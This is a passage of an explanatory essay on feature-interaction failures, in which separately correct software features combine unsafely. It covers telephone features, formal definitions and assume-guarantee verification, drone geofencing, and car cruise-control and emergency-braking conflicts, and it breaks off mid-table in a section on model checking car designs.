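# Feature-interaction failures in autonomous systems: how independently correct behaviours combine into unsafe outcomes

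## Where the idea comes from: telephone features that disturbed each other

A feature-interaction failure occurs when software functions that each work as intended alone break a requirement when they run together. For example, one function keeps a parked car's doors locked against thieves, and another unlocks every door after a collision so that passengers can get out and paramedics can reach them. A thief can trigger the second function and unlock the doors by hitting the front of the car, even though each function would pass a test on its own. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues' research review *Feature interaction* (2002) already described this example as often cited.

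Telephone engineers met the problem first. Computer-controlled switches, which arrived in the 1960s, let telephone companies sell optional features on top of the basic call, and these multiplied. By the late 1980s, their effects on each other had become a crisis for the industry, according to *Feature Interactions* (2014), the record of a Schloss Dagstuhl research seminar. Researchers have since applied the idea to car software, and then to self-driving cars and drones. The telephone cases are still a good place to start because a reader can work through them by hand.

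### The basic terms

A feature is a unit of added functionality with its own purpose. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, written at AT&T, Zave (1999) describes a system built from features as B + F1 + F2 + F3 and so on. B is the base system, such as plain telephone calls, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for composition, which combines the parts so that they run as one. In *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, Braithwaite and Atlee (1994) distinguish the base from a feature by whether it can stand alone. Call waiting is a feature because, unlike plain telephone service, it needs an existing call to modify.

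Suppose a subscriber has two features for a busy line, voice mail and call forwarding, and the composition rule runs only the one with the higher priority. If forwarding ranks higher, callers never reach voice mail on a busy line, although the description of the voice-mail feature says they will. This is a feature interaction, because one feature has changed how another behaves, but it is a desirable one. Zave uses a case like this to show where interactions come from. The rule lets an engineer add forwarding without changing voice mail. Without it, the engineer would have to rewrite the voice-mail condition as "busy, and forwarding does not apply". Interactions are therefore partly a by-product of building features separately, and Zave complains that most of the literature wrongly treats them all as bad.

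A requirement is a statement of what must be true when the system runs, for instance that a blocked caller never gets through. An actuator is a device that carries out a command physically, such as a brake, a throttle or a drone's rotor.

A state machine describes software as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. Zave (1995) draws a fragment of one in *Secrets of call forwarding*. A call begins in the state "dialed" and moves to "blocked", "busy" or "alerting" (the telephone is ringing). From "alerting", it moves to "connected" if someone answers, "abandoned" if the caller hangs up, or "timed-out" if a timer expires. Braithwaite and Atlee stack one such machine per feature on top of the basic call. A message from outside enters at the top of the stack. Each machine can pass it down unchanged, consume it, or consume it and send something different down, so a feature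 low in the stack receives only what the features above it send down.

A mode is a state of the controller that determines who or what is in control and which commands the controller accepts. For example, a car changes modes when the driver takes over from cruise control. A failsafe is an automatic response to a fault, such as a drone flying back to its launch point after losing its radio link.

### One busy line, two correct answers

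Alice subscribes to call waiting and to call forwarding on busy. While she is talking to Bob, Carol calls. Call waiting should play Alice a tone and let her switch to Carol. Call forwarding on busy should send Carol to another number. The same event triggers both features in the same state, and one incoming call cannot go to both places. Whichever feature acts, the other fails to do what Alice subscribed to. If nobody has specified the outcome, the system can reach an undefined state, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's summary.

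Bredereke, in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, saw no way out of this conflict between call waiting and call forwarding except to restrict the features. Engineers have restricted them in more than one way. In the commercial telephone switch described in Cisco's *Network and Subscriber Feature Descriptions* (2011), the first extra call waits and any further calls go to the forwarding number. The mobile telephone standard, 3GPP's *Call Waiting (CW)*, instead distinguishes two kinds of "busy". If the network determines that the line can accept no further call, it forwards the call at once. Otherwise it offers the call to the subscriber, who can answer it, ignore it, or signal "busy" to send it to the forwarding number. This distinction allows the standard to declare that neither feature affects the other. The repair is neat, but it depended on finding an ambiguity in the condition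 the two features shared, and it covers only that pair.

Other pairs of features still produce odd results. If a subscriber on the Cisco switch activates both Do Not Disturb and forwarding on busy, the switch forwards every call, whether or not the line is busy.

### A silenced telephone that rings

One of Zave's examples of a bad interaction also involves Do Not Disturb. Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice calls Bob, the system forwards the call and Carol's telephone rings, because it does not apply Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls. Forwarding worked, and Do Not Disturb still works when someone dials Carol directly.

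The obvious fix, applying Do Not Disturb to forwarded calls as well, is not right in every case. In her 1995 paper, Zave argues that call forwarding covers two different situations. In the first, which she calls "follow me", Bob is staying at Carol's house and wants his calls to reach him there. In the second, "delegate", Bob is unavailable and wants Carol to take his calls. Do Not Disturb is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the telephone should stay silent so that nobody near it is disturbed, or that Carol herself is on holiday and wants no calls.

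If Carol wants silence in the room, the forwarded call should not ring under either kind of forwarding. If Carol is on holiday and Bob is minding her house, a call forwarded to follow him should ring, since it is still for Bob. If Bob has instead delegated his calls to Carol, her holiday setting should stop the call. The same two features therefore need opposite outcomes depending on what their users meant, so no fixed rule for the pair can always be right. Part of the problem was already in the requirements.

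### Two calls that never connect

A feature called Call ASAP connects two people as soon as both their telephones are free. A server monitors which telephones are in use. The feature goes through four steps:

1. It checks that the other person's telephone is idle.
2. It checks that the subscriber's own telephone is idle.
3. It calls the subscriber.
4. It calls the other person and connects the two.

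If any step fails, the feature sets a timer and tries again a short time later.

In Zave's example, Alice and Bob are working together on something urgent. While Alice is on the telephone, each of them activates Call ASAP to reach the other. When Alice hangs up, both copies of the feature detect two idle telephones at about the same moment. Alice's copy calls Alice while Bob's copy calls Bob, so each copy then gets a busy signal from the second telephone, and both attempts fail. Both timers run out at about the same time, and the same sequence repeats. Alice and Bob never talk, even though their telephones are idle between attempts.

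Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which a system keeps running but makes no progress. Alice and Bob want the same call, so their wishes don't conflict. Ranking the features would not help, because the two that interfere are copies of the same feature. The only problem is timing. If one timer ran a few seconds longer than the other, the call would go through, and a tester who started the two copies a minute apart would find no fault. A list of active features is therefore not enough to predict whether they will interact. This limitation matters much more for a machine that has to act within seconds than for a telephone.

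### How many interactions there are

Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, counted the interactions among eight common telephone features, including call waiting, three-way calling, forwarding on a busy line, display of the caller's number and emergency calls to 911. Of the 28 possible pairs, 20 had specified interactions, and some had more than one, for a total of 37.

The count includes only interactions that engineers had already identified, so it is not a failure rate, and it omits any that nobody had yet noticed. Still, it shows that interaction was normal among ordinary features that all modify the same basic call, occurring in about 71% of pairs.

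With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Any set of two or more features might also behave in a way that none of its smaller subsets does, and the number of such sets, 2ⁿ − n − 1, grows much faster than the number of pairs.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three | All groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 | 247 |
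| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

Fifty is a realistic number, since the Cisco switch allows up to 50 services per subscriber and a service can bundle up to ten features. Most of these groups are presumably harmless, but somebody has to establish that. Even the last column understates the work, because it leaves out the order and timing of events and the features that belong to other people. Calder and colleagues give an example involving two people's features, in which a subscriber who has blocked outgoing calls to a certain number dials a friend whose busy line forwards to that number. Neither subscriber has a conflicting pair of features.

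### Causes that carry over to machines that move

Zave lists eight common causes of feature interaction. Four of them belong mostly to communication between people:

- Some features make exceptions to more general ones.
- The parties to a call have conflicting goals.
- One feature fills a role to which another feature refers.
- Features use protocols designed for two parties with more than two.

Looser versions of these turn up elsewhere too, but the other four carry over to cars and drones almost unchanged.

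- Features compete for a shared resource. Zave's example is the voice channel to a user. In a car the resource is the brakes, the throttle or the steering. Two features can each send a sensible command, and the actuator can follow only one of them.
- One signal means more than one thing. Griffeth found four meanings for the "flash", a brief press of the telephone's hook: get a dial tone, add a party to the call, switch to the held call, or drop the last party added. Her own household suffered from it. Someone would hang up on voice mail too briefly, the switch would register a flash and put voice mail on hold, and after the next call the telephone would ring to offer the family its own voice-mail menu. The thief's blow to the parked car is the same kind of confusion, with an impact standing for both "accident" and "attack".
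- Several treatments exist for one condition. A busy line can lead to forwarding, voice mail or a later retry. An obstacle ahead can lead to braking or to steering around it, and half of each may be worse than either.
- Features rest on assumptions about technology, which then changes. Engineers programmed a call-waiting feature to interrupt every channel to the held party, which was sensible when calls carried only voice. On a video telephone the same feature also cuts off the picture. A braking feature tuned for one sensor can go wrong in the same way once a later model has another.

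Internet telephony eased only one of the eight causes, the overloaded signals, so Zave's answer to people who hoped it would make the problem disappear was "Not a chance". The other seven causes never depended on the old telephone network, which is a good reason to expect them in other kinds of software.

### What telephone researchers tried

Calder and colleagues sorted the research on telephone features into three lines of work: techniques that act while the features run, software engineering, and formal methods. The numbers of publications in each were in a ratio of roughly 1:2:4, respectively.

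Software engineering approaches aim to prevent bad interactions through the way developers design and build the system. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave began one of the most developed attempts in 1996. In their architecture, *Distributed Feature Composition*, each feature is a separate box, and the signals of a call pass through a chain of these boxes. By the project's own account, its team used the architecture to deliver eleven advanced features in two months for an AT&T internet telephone service that went on to serve 100,000 customers. The review came before that success, and it found too little published evidence to judge this line of work as a whole. The papers on complete development processes reported no experimental results. The chain also suits a telephone call, which runs more or less in a line from one party to the other, better than it suits a car, where features run in parallel.

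Formal methods describe features in mathematics or logic so that a program can search the descriptions for conflicts. *Feature specification and automated conflict detection* (Felty and Namjoshi, 2003) describes features in temporal logic, which can express statements such as "this always holds" or "this eventually happens". In essence, two features conflict if no system that obeys the basic rules of telephony could satisfy both descriptions. Existing model checkers, programs that explore the possible behaviours of a model, can check for this automatically before anyone has built the feature. However, Calder and colleagues found that the number of states to explore grew so quickly that only a few approaches that modelled the features' behaviour could cover them all. A new feature also nearly always changes the base service, which invalidates earlier conclusions about it. The results apply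 to the real switch only to the extent that the model resembles it.

Run-time techniques deal with interactions only once the features are active. A feature manager built by Dave Marples and Evan Magill detects an interaction when more than one feature tries to handle the same event. It then tries out possible responses, rolls back the ones it does not want, and chooses by a simple order of precedence. It needs no advance knowledge of the features, so it can work with products from rival companies, but it also has little information on which to base its choice. Calder and colleagues report that many run-time approaches settled for ending the call, which they defend on the grounds that losing a single call matters little and at most annoys the users. A car at speed or a drone in the air has no equivalent of ending the call.

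The review's verdict was mixed. Most experiments had only rediscovered known interactions, although competitors in two detection contests found unexpected ones. The authors' "pessimistic answer" was that the problem remained unresolved. They did not think this was the whole truth, because work on formal methods had greatly improved the understanding of why adding features is hard.

### The spread to other software

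By July 2014, when researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss the problem, it had appeared in internet applications, self-adapting systems, cars and computational biology. In *Feature Interactions*, the organisers, Apel, Atlee and colleagues (2014), called the telephone work foundational and very successful, a kinder judgement than the earlier review's. They also considered it limited, because it relied on assumptions that hold only for telephone systems. They did not think that writing down every interaction in advance was a general alternative for systems with thousands of features.

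The participants did not fully agree on what a feature was. Jackson saw features as a system's behaviours, while Christian Kästner, who studies configurable software, saw them as configuration options that someone switches on or off. Perrouin, in *Dagstuhl Seminar 14281*, looked for a position between the two. Both senses matter for a drone, which has behaviours such as returning home and many settings that alter them. Twelve years later, the question was still open enough that Thüm (2026), in *What is a Feature Interaction?*, began a talk with the definition.

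## What counts as a feature-interaction failure

Researchers have given at least three answers to the question in Thüm's title, and the number of interactions an engineer counts in a system depends on which answer they use.

### From any effect to a broken requirement

Braithwaite and Atlee gave the loosest definition in 1994, under which a feature interaction occurs when one feature affects the behaviour of another. Call forwarding that takes precedence over voice mail counts, and so does an emergency brake that overrides cruise control. Engineers can apply this definition without deciding what the system should do, so it is useful for listing possible failures, but it doesn't show which interactions need fixing.

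A 2013 textbook by Sven Apel, Don Batory, Christian Kästner and Gunter Saake gives a stricter definition, which Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) took as their starting point in *WIFI*. It defines an interaction as "an emergent behavior that cannot be easily deduced" from the behaviours of the individual features. The word "easily" is a problem because it makes the definition depend on who is examining the software. An engineer with twenty years in brake control may foresee an interaction that surprises a newcomer.

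The strictest answer brings in requirements. Calder and colleagues found the same basic test in all the formal methods that described both what features do and what they must achieve. With R for a requirement, two features fail the test when

F₁ ⊨ R₁ and F₂ ⊨ R₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ R₁ ∧ R₂

Here F₁ and F₂ are features on the same base system, and R₁ and R₂ are their requirements. The symbol ⊨ ("satisfies") means that the system on the left meets the requirement on the right in every possible run, while ⊭ means that at least one possible run, however rare, breaks the requirement. ⊕ is composition, and ∧ is "and". A feature-interaction failure therefore occurs when each feature meets its requirement alone but the two together do not meet both.

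Classen, Heymans and Schobbens (2008), in *What's in a Feature?*, extended the test to any number of features and to the world around them. They describe a feature by its requirement R, its assumptions about the world W, and its specification S, which lays down what the software does. In a burglar alarm, R is that the police hear of any burglar. W includes the facts that burglars move about and that a movement sensor watches the house. S is that the software alerts the police when the sensor detects movement. S and W together entail R, so the alarm is correct alone. By their definition, n features interact if three conditions hold:

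- Each feature is correct alone: Sᵢ and Wᵢ entail Rᵢ, for every i from 1 to n.
- The n features together are not: S₁ to Sₙ and W₁ to Wₙ do not entail R₁ ∧ … ∧ Rₙ.
- After the removal of any one feature, the rest together meet their requirements.

The last condition prevents one fault from being counted many times. In a system with 20 features, any given pair belongs to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 sets of features. Without the condition, each of those sets could count as a separate interaction.

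W matters most when features interact only through the physical world. The smart home in the same paper also has a ceiling fan. Suppose the movement sensor detects the turning blades, and the police should come only for burglars. Switching on the fan then brings the police, even though the fan software sends nothing to the alarm software and an engineer who searches the code for shared variables will find no link. Cars and drones have many connections like this, through speed, weight, battery charge and whatever the sensors can detect.

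The strict definition may cover cases that the textbook definition leaves out. For example, the clash between call waiting and forwarding on busy breaks a requirement, but it arguably falls outside the textbook definition because anyone who reads the descriptions of the two features can deduce that they will clash. A surprising but harmless side effect meets only the textbook definition.

The strict definition also applies only where there is a requirement. As Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2013) put it in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, "Talking about feature interactions without talking about specifications makes little sense." Some requirements are implicit, such as that a program should not crash. Someone has to set the others, such as a tester who decides which simulated drives pass. A model that learned to drive from examples may have no written requirement of its own.

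### Why some interactions are wanted

Besides voice mail, Zave gives another example of a wanted interaction. A doctor calls a patient from home, and an identification feature displays the doctor's professional address instead of the home number. The patient calls back after the doctor has gone out. Because the call goes to the professional address, a "Find Me" feature can track the doctor down. Without the identification feature, the telephone would have rung in an empty house. Features can also help each other inside programs. Apel and Kolesnikov's group point out that encryption takes less computing once another feature has compressed the data. An architecture that prevented features from affecting each other would lose these benefits, and in a car it would stop the emergency brake from overriding cruise control.

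The strict definition can count an intended interaction as a failure. If call forwarding takes priority over voice mail, for example, it violates the voice-mail requirement unless that requirement includes the exception. Apel and colleagues accept this consequence. They count only violations as interactions, so anyone who wants to expose a desirable one has to adapt the specification. The requirements therefore reflect judgements about what people want, and two companies with different wishes could reach different verdicts on identical software.

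Zave agrees that the boundary is often subjective. She considers a composition bad whenever it contradicts itself or violates a well-established global principle, but telephony has few such principles. The boundary is clearer for cars and drones, because the rule that they must not hit people doesn't depend on a user's preferences.

### When no good action exists, and when the system misses one

The formula shows that a composition broke a requirement, but not whether any other composition could have met both requirements, which matters for repairs.

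A hypothetical drone has two features, Return and Fence, each of which works when used alone. Return must bring the drone back to its launch point within 180 seconds of losing the radio link, because the battery will not last longer. Fence must keep the drone inside a permitted area.

Suppose the launch point lies outside the permitted area, perhaps because the operator redrew the area after take-off. The drone now has to reach a place it may not enter. These requirements conflict because no route satisfies both. No rule for combining the features can resolve this, so somebody has to relax or abandon a requirement.

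Suppose the launch point is back inside the permitted area, which is now an L made of two strips, each 1,000 metres long and 200 metres wide. The drone is in the middle of one strip, 100 metres from its far end, and the launch point is in the matching position on the other. Return steers straight for home, along a 1,131-metre line that crosses forbidden ground. Fence stops the drone at the boundary, where it hovers until its battery runs out. The shortest legal path, round the inner corner of the L, is 1,414 metres long and takes 141 seconds at 10 metres per second. This is a bad resolution because the composition produced an unsatisfactory action when a satisfactory one was available. A route planner that treated the fence as an obstacle would fix the problem without changing either requirement.

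A bad resolution can turn into a conflict if it lasts. The drone reaches the boundary after 14 seconds, and from there the shortest legal route home takes another 131 seconds. Once it has hovered for about 35 seconds, it can no longer get home both legally and in time.

The telephone cases divide the same way. Call waiting and forwarding on busy have conflicting requirements, but the two copies of Call ASAP only needed different timing.

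*Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden et al., 2023) describes a drone that is carrying an organ for transplant when turbulence drains its battery. One feature must land the drone on the nearest land once the charge falls below 10%, and another must reach the hospital before the organ expires. Unless the hospital is the nearest land, no flight meets both requirements as written. Chu, Shedden and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing a requirement, for instance by lowering the threshold to 5%, which they acknowledge raises the risk of running out of charge before landing.

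### Neighbouring ideas

A faulty component violates its requirement even when it runs alone. If Fence lets the drone out when it is the only feature running, then F₂ ⊨ R₂ is false and the failure is not an interaction. Böhm and colleagues include a similar case in their slides, in which a program with two optional features compiles but fails a test. The failure looks like an interaction, but the defect is in the base code.

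When a requirement is missing, the system can meet every requirement the engineers wrote down and still produce a bad result. Suppose the drone gets home legally and in time by flying low over a school playground. Neither Return nor Fence has a requirement about playgrounds, so the formula detects no failure. Once someone writes the requirement, the same flight may count as an interaction or as a plain fault in Return, depending on what Return does alone.

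In a cascading failure, one part breaks and causes others to fail. For example, a drone's motor stops, the others overheat from the extra load, and the drone falls. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads fast. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, noted that Perrow concentrated on accidents that follow from failures, whereas parts that have not failed can also interact unsafely. A feature-interaction failure can still begin with a fault, which can blur the distinction. Losing the radio link is a fault, for instance, but Return exists to handle it. If Return and Fence each respond as designed and the drone is still lost, the fault only triggered the interaction that caused the loss.

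The closest neighbouring concept is safety engineer Nancy Leveson's "component interaction accident". In *Engineering a Safer World*, she defines it as an accident that arises from interactions among components that all satisfy their own requirements. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which were normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean a landing, so the software shut down the descent engines and the spacecraft crashed.

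Leveson's category includes interactions among mechanical parts, people and organisations as well as software, but it covers only accidents, which involve a loss, and a requirement can break without one. Leveson uses "failure" for a component that does not perform its intended function. In a feature-interaction failure, the composition fails even though no feature fails in her sense.

Emergent behaviour is a much broader term that covers anything a system does that its parts do not do separately. A traffic jam is emergent, for example, but it can form without violating any car's requirements.

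"Feature interaction" has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, as in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021). There, a feature is an input variable, such as a patient's age, and an interaction is a joint effect of two inputs on a prediction, beyond their separate effects.

### Does verifying each part verify the whole?

Classen and colleagues state flatly that nobody can prove a system correct by proving each feature separately. The argument for this runs as follows:

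1. To verify a feature alone is to show that it meets its requirement in every situation that can arise when it runs on the base system.
2. A second feature can create situations that could not arise before, because the two share actuators, signals and surroundings.
3. The proof about the first feature does not cover those new situations.
4. So even with a proof for each feature, the composition may break a requirement.

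*Feature-Aware Verification* (Apel, Speidel and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from an e-mail system in which one feature encrypts outgoing mail if it has the recipient's key, and another forwards incoming mail. One host sends an encrypted message to a second host, which forwards it to a third. If the second host has no key for the third, it forwards the message in plain text, which violates the encryption feature's requirement that encrypted mail must never later be sent unencrypted.

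Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because a proof can cover more than the base system if the engineer allows for other features from the start. For example, an engineer might prove that Fence keeps the drone inside the boundary, whatever the other features command, provided that nothing alters the motor commands after Fence has corrected them. If that condition still holds when Return is added, Return cannot break Fence's requirement, and the engineer does not have to analyse Return's route planning.

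This is the idea behind assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract (A, G), in which G is what the part guarantees and A is what it assumes about everything around it. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) credits the approach to work by Abadi and Lamport in 1995, among others. The basic rule for two parts M₁ and M₂, which appears in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (2012), comes to this:

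- M₁ has property P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
- M₂ satisfies A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together have property P.

The rule is sound, so the slogan "verifying the parts never verifies the whole" is false. Still, proving that each feature meets its own requirement is not enough. Someone also has to check each feature's assumptions against what the other features do, and that check would reveal the interaction.

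It is also easy to get wrong. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract if the assumption A implies the guarantee G, which is the usual reading. The implication is true whenever A is false. Suppose Return's contract assumes that the straight line home lies inside the permitted area. Over the L-shaped area that assumption is false, so Return satisfies its contract even though the drone hovers until its battery dies. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) gives a deliberate toy example in which one can prove that a participant in a database protocol keeps the data consistent by assuming that no participant ever aborts. The proof is valid, but it doesn't cover runs in which a participant aborts.

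The review *Handling state space explosion in verification of component-based systems* (2017) reports that users traditionally wrote the assumptions themselves, which strongly limited the method in practice. However, a component with finitely many states always has a weakest assumption, which is the least that its surroundings must do for it to keep its property. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) reports that a program can construct this assumption. I expect this to catch a forgotten feature that acts through a channel in the model, but it can't help with the ceiling fan if the model omits the fan's blades.

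Assumptions can also be circular. Return may assume that Fence never blocks its route, while Fence assumes that Return never heads for the boundary. Each guarantee then depends on the other, and neither has been established. The basic rule does not allow this kind of reasoning, though other rules do under extra conditions.

### Correct against which specification?

A sceptic could argue that the features were never correct. On this view, Return passed its tests because its specification left out fences, and it would have failed against a proper one. "Independently correct" would then mean only "correct against a specification that left out the other feature".

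Calder and colleagues quote Hoover and Rochefort, who regarded initial "accidental" correctness as a major cause of feature interactions. In the e-mail system, for example, a client that lacks the forwarding feature never sends a received message on to anyone, so the encryption feature meets its requirement without doing anything.

But the objection goes too far, because a requirement can be complete without naming the other feature. In the same example, the encryption requirement was correct even though it didn't mention forwarding. It required only that a message that arrived encrypted not leave in plain text. Apel and colleagues gave their verification tool specifications that were each restricted to one feature and the features it directly builds on, and the tool found all the interactions in the e-mail client. The developers had left out the assumption that no other part of the program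 would send received mail onwards.

"Independently correct" is therefore a relative claim. It means that the feature meets its requirement under the assumptions its developers made, so testing it alone will not reveal the problem. Developers often could not include every other feature in those assumptions, and asking them to would defeat the purpose of building features separately. For example, Thomas Thüm, one of the *WIFI* group, had used a baby-monitor app for months when an automatic update to Skype added a prompt before every call on his phone, asking whether to place it through Skype. The monitor could then no longer phone a parent unless someone tapped the screen first. On his slide about the incident, Thüm asks which of 3.5 million Android apps interact, and whom to blame.

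### Interactions that no pair shows

Three features can fail together even when every pair of them works. Suppose the drone has a third feature, Clearance, which keeps it at least 30 metres from any structure. The only legal way home is now through a 50-metre-wide corridor, with a mast in the middle that is too tall to fly over. This example assumes that the composition finds a satisfactory route whenever one exists.

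| Return | Fence | Clearance | What the drone does | Requirements of active features met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | Continues its mission | Yes |
| on | off | off | Flies home | Yes |
| off | on | off | Stays in the area | Yes |
| off | off | on | Keeps 30 metres from the mast | Yes |
| on | on | off | Passes close to the mast and gets home | Yes |
| on | off | on | Leaves the area to fly round the mast | Yes |
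| off | on | on | Stays on its own side of the mast | Yes |
| on | on | on | Has no acceptable route | No |

The three requirements conflict only when all of them apply. The drone can get past the mast if any one is dropped, so a team that tested every pair would find no conflict.

Researchers count the order of an interaction differently. Apel and Kolesnikov's group define it as the number of features minus one, so a pair has order one and this trio has order two. Dubslaff, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *Causality in Configurable Software Systems*, count the settings, so the trio is a three-way interaction. In their definition, a set of t settings is a witness to a t-way interaction if every valid configuration with those settings shows the effect and no set of t − 1 settings guarantees it. A setting can be "off" as well as "on", which matters for testing. In one collection of bugs that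 Böhm and colleagues cite, testers would find 96% by enabling every feature and then disabling one at a time.

Adding a feature can also resolve an interaction. In an example from Classen and colleagues, two logging features need the same printer, and whichever acquires it first locks the other out. A third feature that shares the printer between them removes the problem. The pair still meets all three conditions for an interaction, so an engineer who applied their definition literally would report a fault that no user of the full system could encounter.

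How common higher-order interactions are depends on whether one counts them in source code or in effects that users could notice. Apel and Kolesnikov's group examined four large programs and found interactions above order one in all of them, up to order 33 in the Linux kernel. The Linux figure comes from counting how deeply options nest in the source code, so it doesn't show that 34 features ever misbehaved together. High orders were rare among the effects a user could notice, which were reported faults in the GCC compiler and changes in the speed of the Apache web server. The group cautioned against generalising from these preliminary results, and none of the four programs is an autonomous system.

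## Conflicting commands in cars, and finding them in designs and code

The features of a car act on a few shared physical parts, mainly the brakes, throttle and steering, but different companies usually build these features. *Detection of Feature Interactions in Automotive Active Safety Features* (Juarez Dominguez, 2012) describes an industry in which suppliers develop most of the parts and the manufacturer creates only about a quarter of the product's value. The manufacturer has to integrate the software, often with only a black-box specification of each piece. This division of labour worked well for mechanical parts, which engineers had spent a century making independent of each other, but it works less well for software that can apply the brakes on its own. Buyers also choose some features when they order a car, so a supplier can't assume that any other feature will be present.

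Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems*, counted the dependencies between features of a future BMW sports utility vehicle. They defined a dependency as any case where part of one feature sent data to part of another. The 94 driving and driver-assistance features had 1,451 dependencies, and only nine features had none. One feature influenced 53 others. Four BMW experts reviewed a sample of the dependencies in their own areas and had not known about 58% of them, although they could explain most of these after looking at the signals involved. A dependency is only a place where an interaction could occur, and most are presumably harmless, but an engineer who doesn't know about one won't check it after changing a feature.

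### Cruise control against emergency braking

Adaptive cruise control slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead and, as Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control* explains, accelerates back to the driver's chosen speed when the lane clears. Automatic emergency braking detects obstacles in the car's path and brakes to avoid them or soften the impact, according to Transport Canada's *How this technology works*. Each system is useful alone, but the two can issue opposite commands at the same time.

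Suppose a car is following another at 72 km/h, with cruise control set to 100 km/h. The vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary car.

1. Cruise control has lost the vehicle it was following. Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* warns that above about 30 km/h the feature ignores a stationary vehicle in this situation and accelerates to the stored speed. It therefore commands more throttle.
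2. Emergency braking detects the stationary car 30 metres ahead and commands full braking. At a deceleration of 8 m/s² the car needs 25 metres to stop, so emergency braking alone would leave 5 metres to spare.
3. Both commands reach the integration component, the software that receives the commands of all features and decides what to send to each actuator. Suppose it obeys whichever command arrived last, and cruise control sends commands more often. The throttle command keeps replacing the brake command.
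4. Cruise control switches off after half a second, and the brake command gets through. By then the car has covered 10 metres and sped up slightly. It needs 26 metres to stop and has 20, so it hits the stationary car at about 36 km/h.

Volvo documents the behaviour in step 1, but the rule in step 3 is a hypothetical design mistake and does not describe any Volvo. With that mistake, cruise control overrides emergency braking although nobody decided that it should. Neither feature has a bug. Cruise control meets its specification, because Volvo leaves the driver to respond to stationary vehicles, and emergency braking sends the correct request in time.

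Cruise control also affects emergency braking even when their commands don't conflict, because the distance it keeps determines how much room the car has to stop. One entry in the *Government Agency Student Poster Competition* argues that engineers need to redesign those distances to be compatible with emergency braking.

### How car features get in each other's way

The simplest conflict is between two features that command the same actuator. Cruise control uses only about 40% of the car's braking capacity, according to Volvo's *Adaptive Cruise Control and collision warning*. If the vehicle ahead brakes to a halt, cruise control may therefore request 40% while emergency braking requests full braking. Both requests would slow the car, but the outcome depends on which one the brakes apply. With the same speed and the same 30 metres as before, a car braking at 40% would hit the obstacle at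 about 52 km/h.

Features can also command different actuators that affect the same physical quantity. Brake and throttle both change the car's speed, as in the example above. *Detecting Feature-Interaction Symptoms in Automotive Software using Lightweight Analysis* (Muscedere, Hackman and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which cruise control accelerates while a lane-centring feature turns the wheels, and the combined sideways force rolls the car over. A real case involved the 2010 Toyota Prius, which slows down both with hydraulic brakes and by turning its motion into electricity. In *Feature-Oriented Requirements*, Atlee (2021) describes how the braking force fell after the anti-lock system had acted, which lengthened the stopping distance. There were 62 reported crashes and 12 injuries.

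A third source of problems is a shared sensor or variable. In one Jaguar model, emergency braking still works when the driver has switched cruise control off, but both features use the same radar, so heavy rain or snow that blocks it can affect both. This is more a shared weakness than an interaction, since neither feature has changed the other. A shared variable can produce a true interaction. In the self-driving software that Muscedere and colleagues examined, messages from different features could overwrite the same variable, whose value determined the receiving feature's state.

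Finally, features can affect each other through the road. Atlee's example is cruise control on a slippery surface. The wheels slip, so traction control applies the brakes. The car slows, so cruise control increases engine power to restore the speed. The driver feels sudden acceleration and may struggle to control the car. Neither feature needs to send the other any data, so a count like the BMW one would miss the connection, as Vogelsang and Fuhrmann acknowledge. Atlee's listed remedy is to advise drivers against using cruise control on slippery roads.

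### Model-checking the designs

Car companies often design features in Stateflow, a tool for drawing state machines. Juarez Dominguez wanted to find every conflict between such designs before anyone built them. No public set of models existed, so she modelled seven features herself, basing some on a supplier's descriptions. The seven include cruise control, collision avoidance, lane guidance, parking aids and one that pulls the car over for emergency vehicles.

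Her translator turns each design into input for the model checker SMV. A group of states becomes a variable whose value records which state is active, and each transition becomes a rule for the variable's next value. A feature can take several small steps to react, so the combined model holds the inputs fixed until both features have finished and only then compares their commands.

For two features that both brake, on a scale from 0 to 100, the property is

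G ¬(|brake₁ − brake₂| > 30)

G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the two requests must never differ by more than 30. For different actuators with one physical effect, an example is

G ¬(brake₁ > 40 ∧ throttle₂ > 30)

These properties don't refer to what the features are for, so engineers can reuse them when they add a new feature. They depend on the thresholds, which Juarez Dominguez chose herself for the study but expects experts to supply in practice.

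The property for throttle and steering, as written, misses acceleration during a right turn. It flags throttle above 40 together with steering above 0, but the models represent a left turn as 1 and a right turn as −1. The feature that pulls over for emergency vehicles steers right, so its clash with cruise control was found only through the throttle and brake properties.

She ran 22 checks for shared actuators, one for each actuator that a pair of features shared, and found conflicts in four. She also found conflicts in four of another 27 checks for different actuators.

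| Features | Conflicting commands | Distinct paths to the conflict | Time to list the paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane guide, emergency-vehicle avoidance | Steering in opposite directions | 9 | 5 minutes |
| Parking-space centring, emergency-vehicle avoidance | Steering in opposite directions | 3 | 22 seconds |
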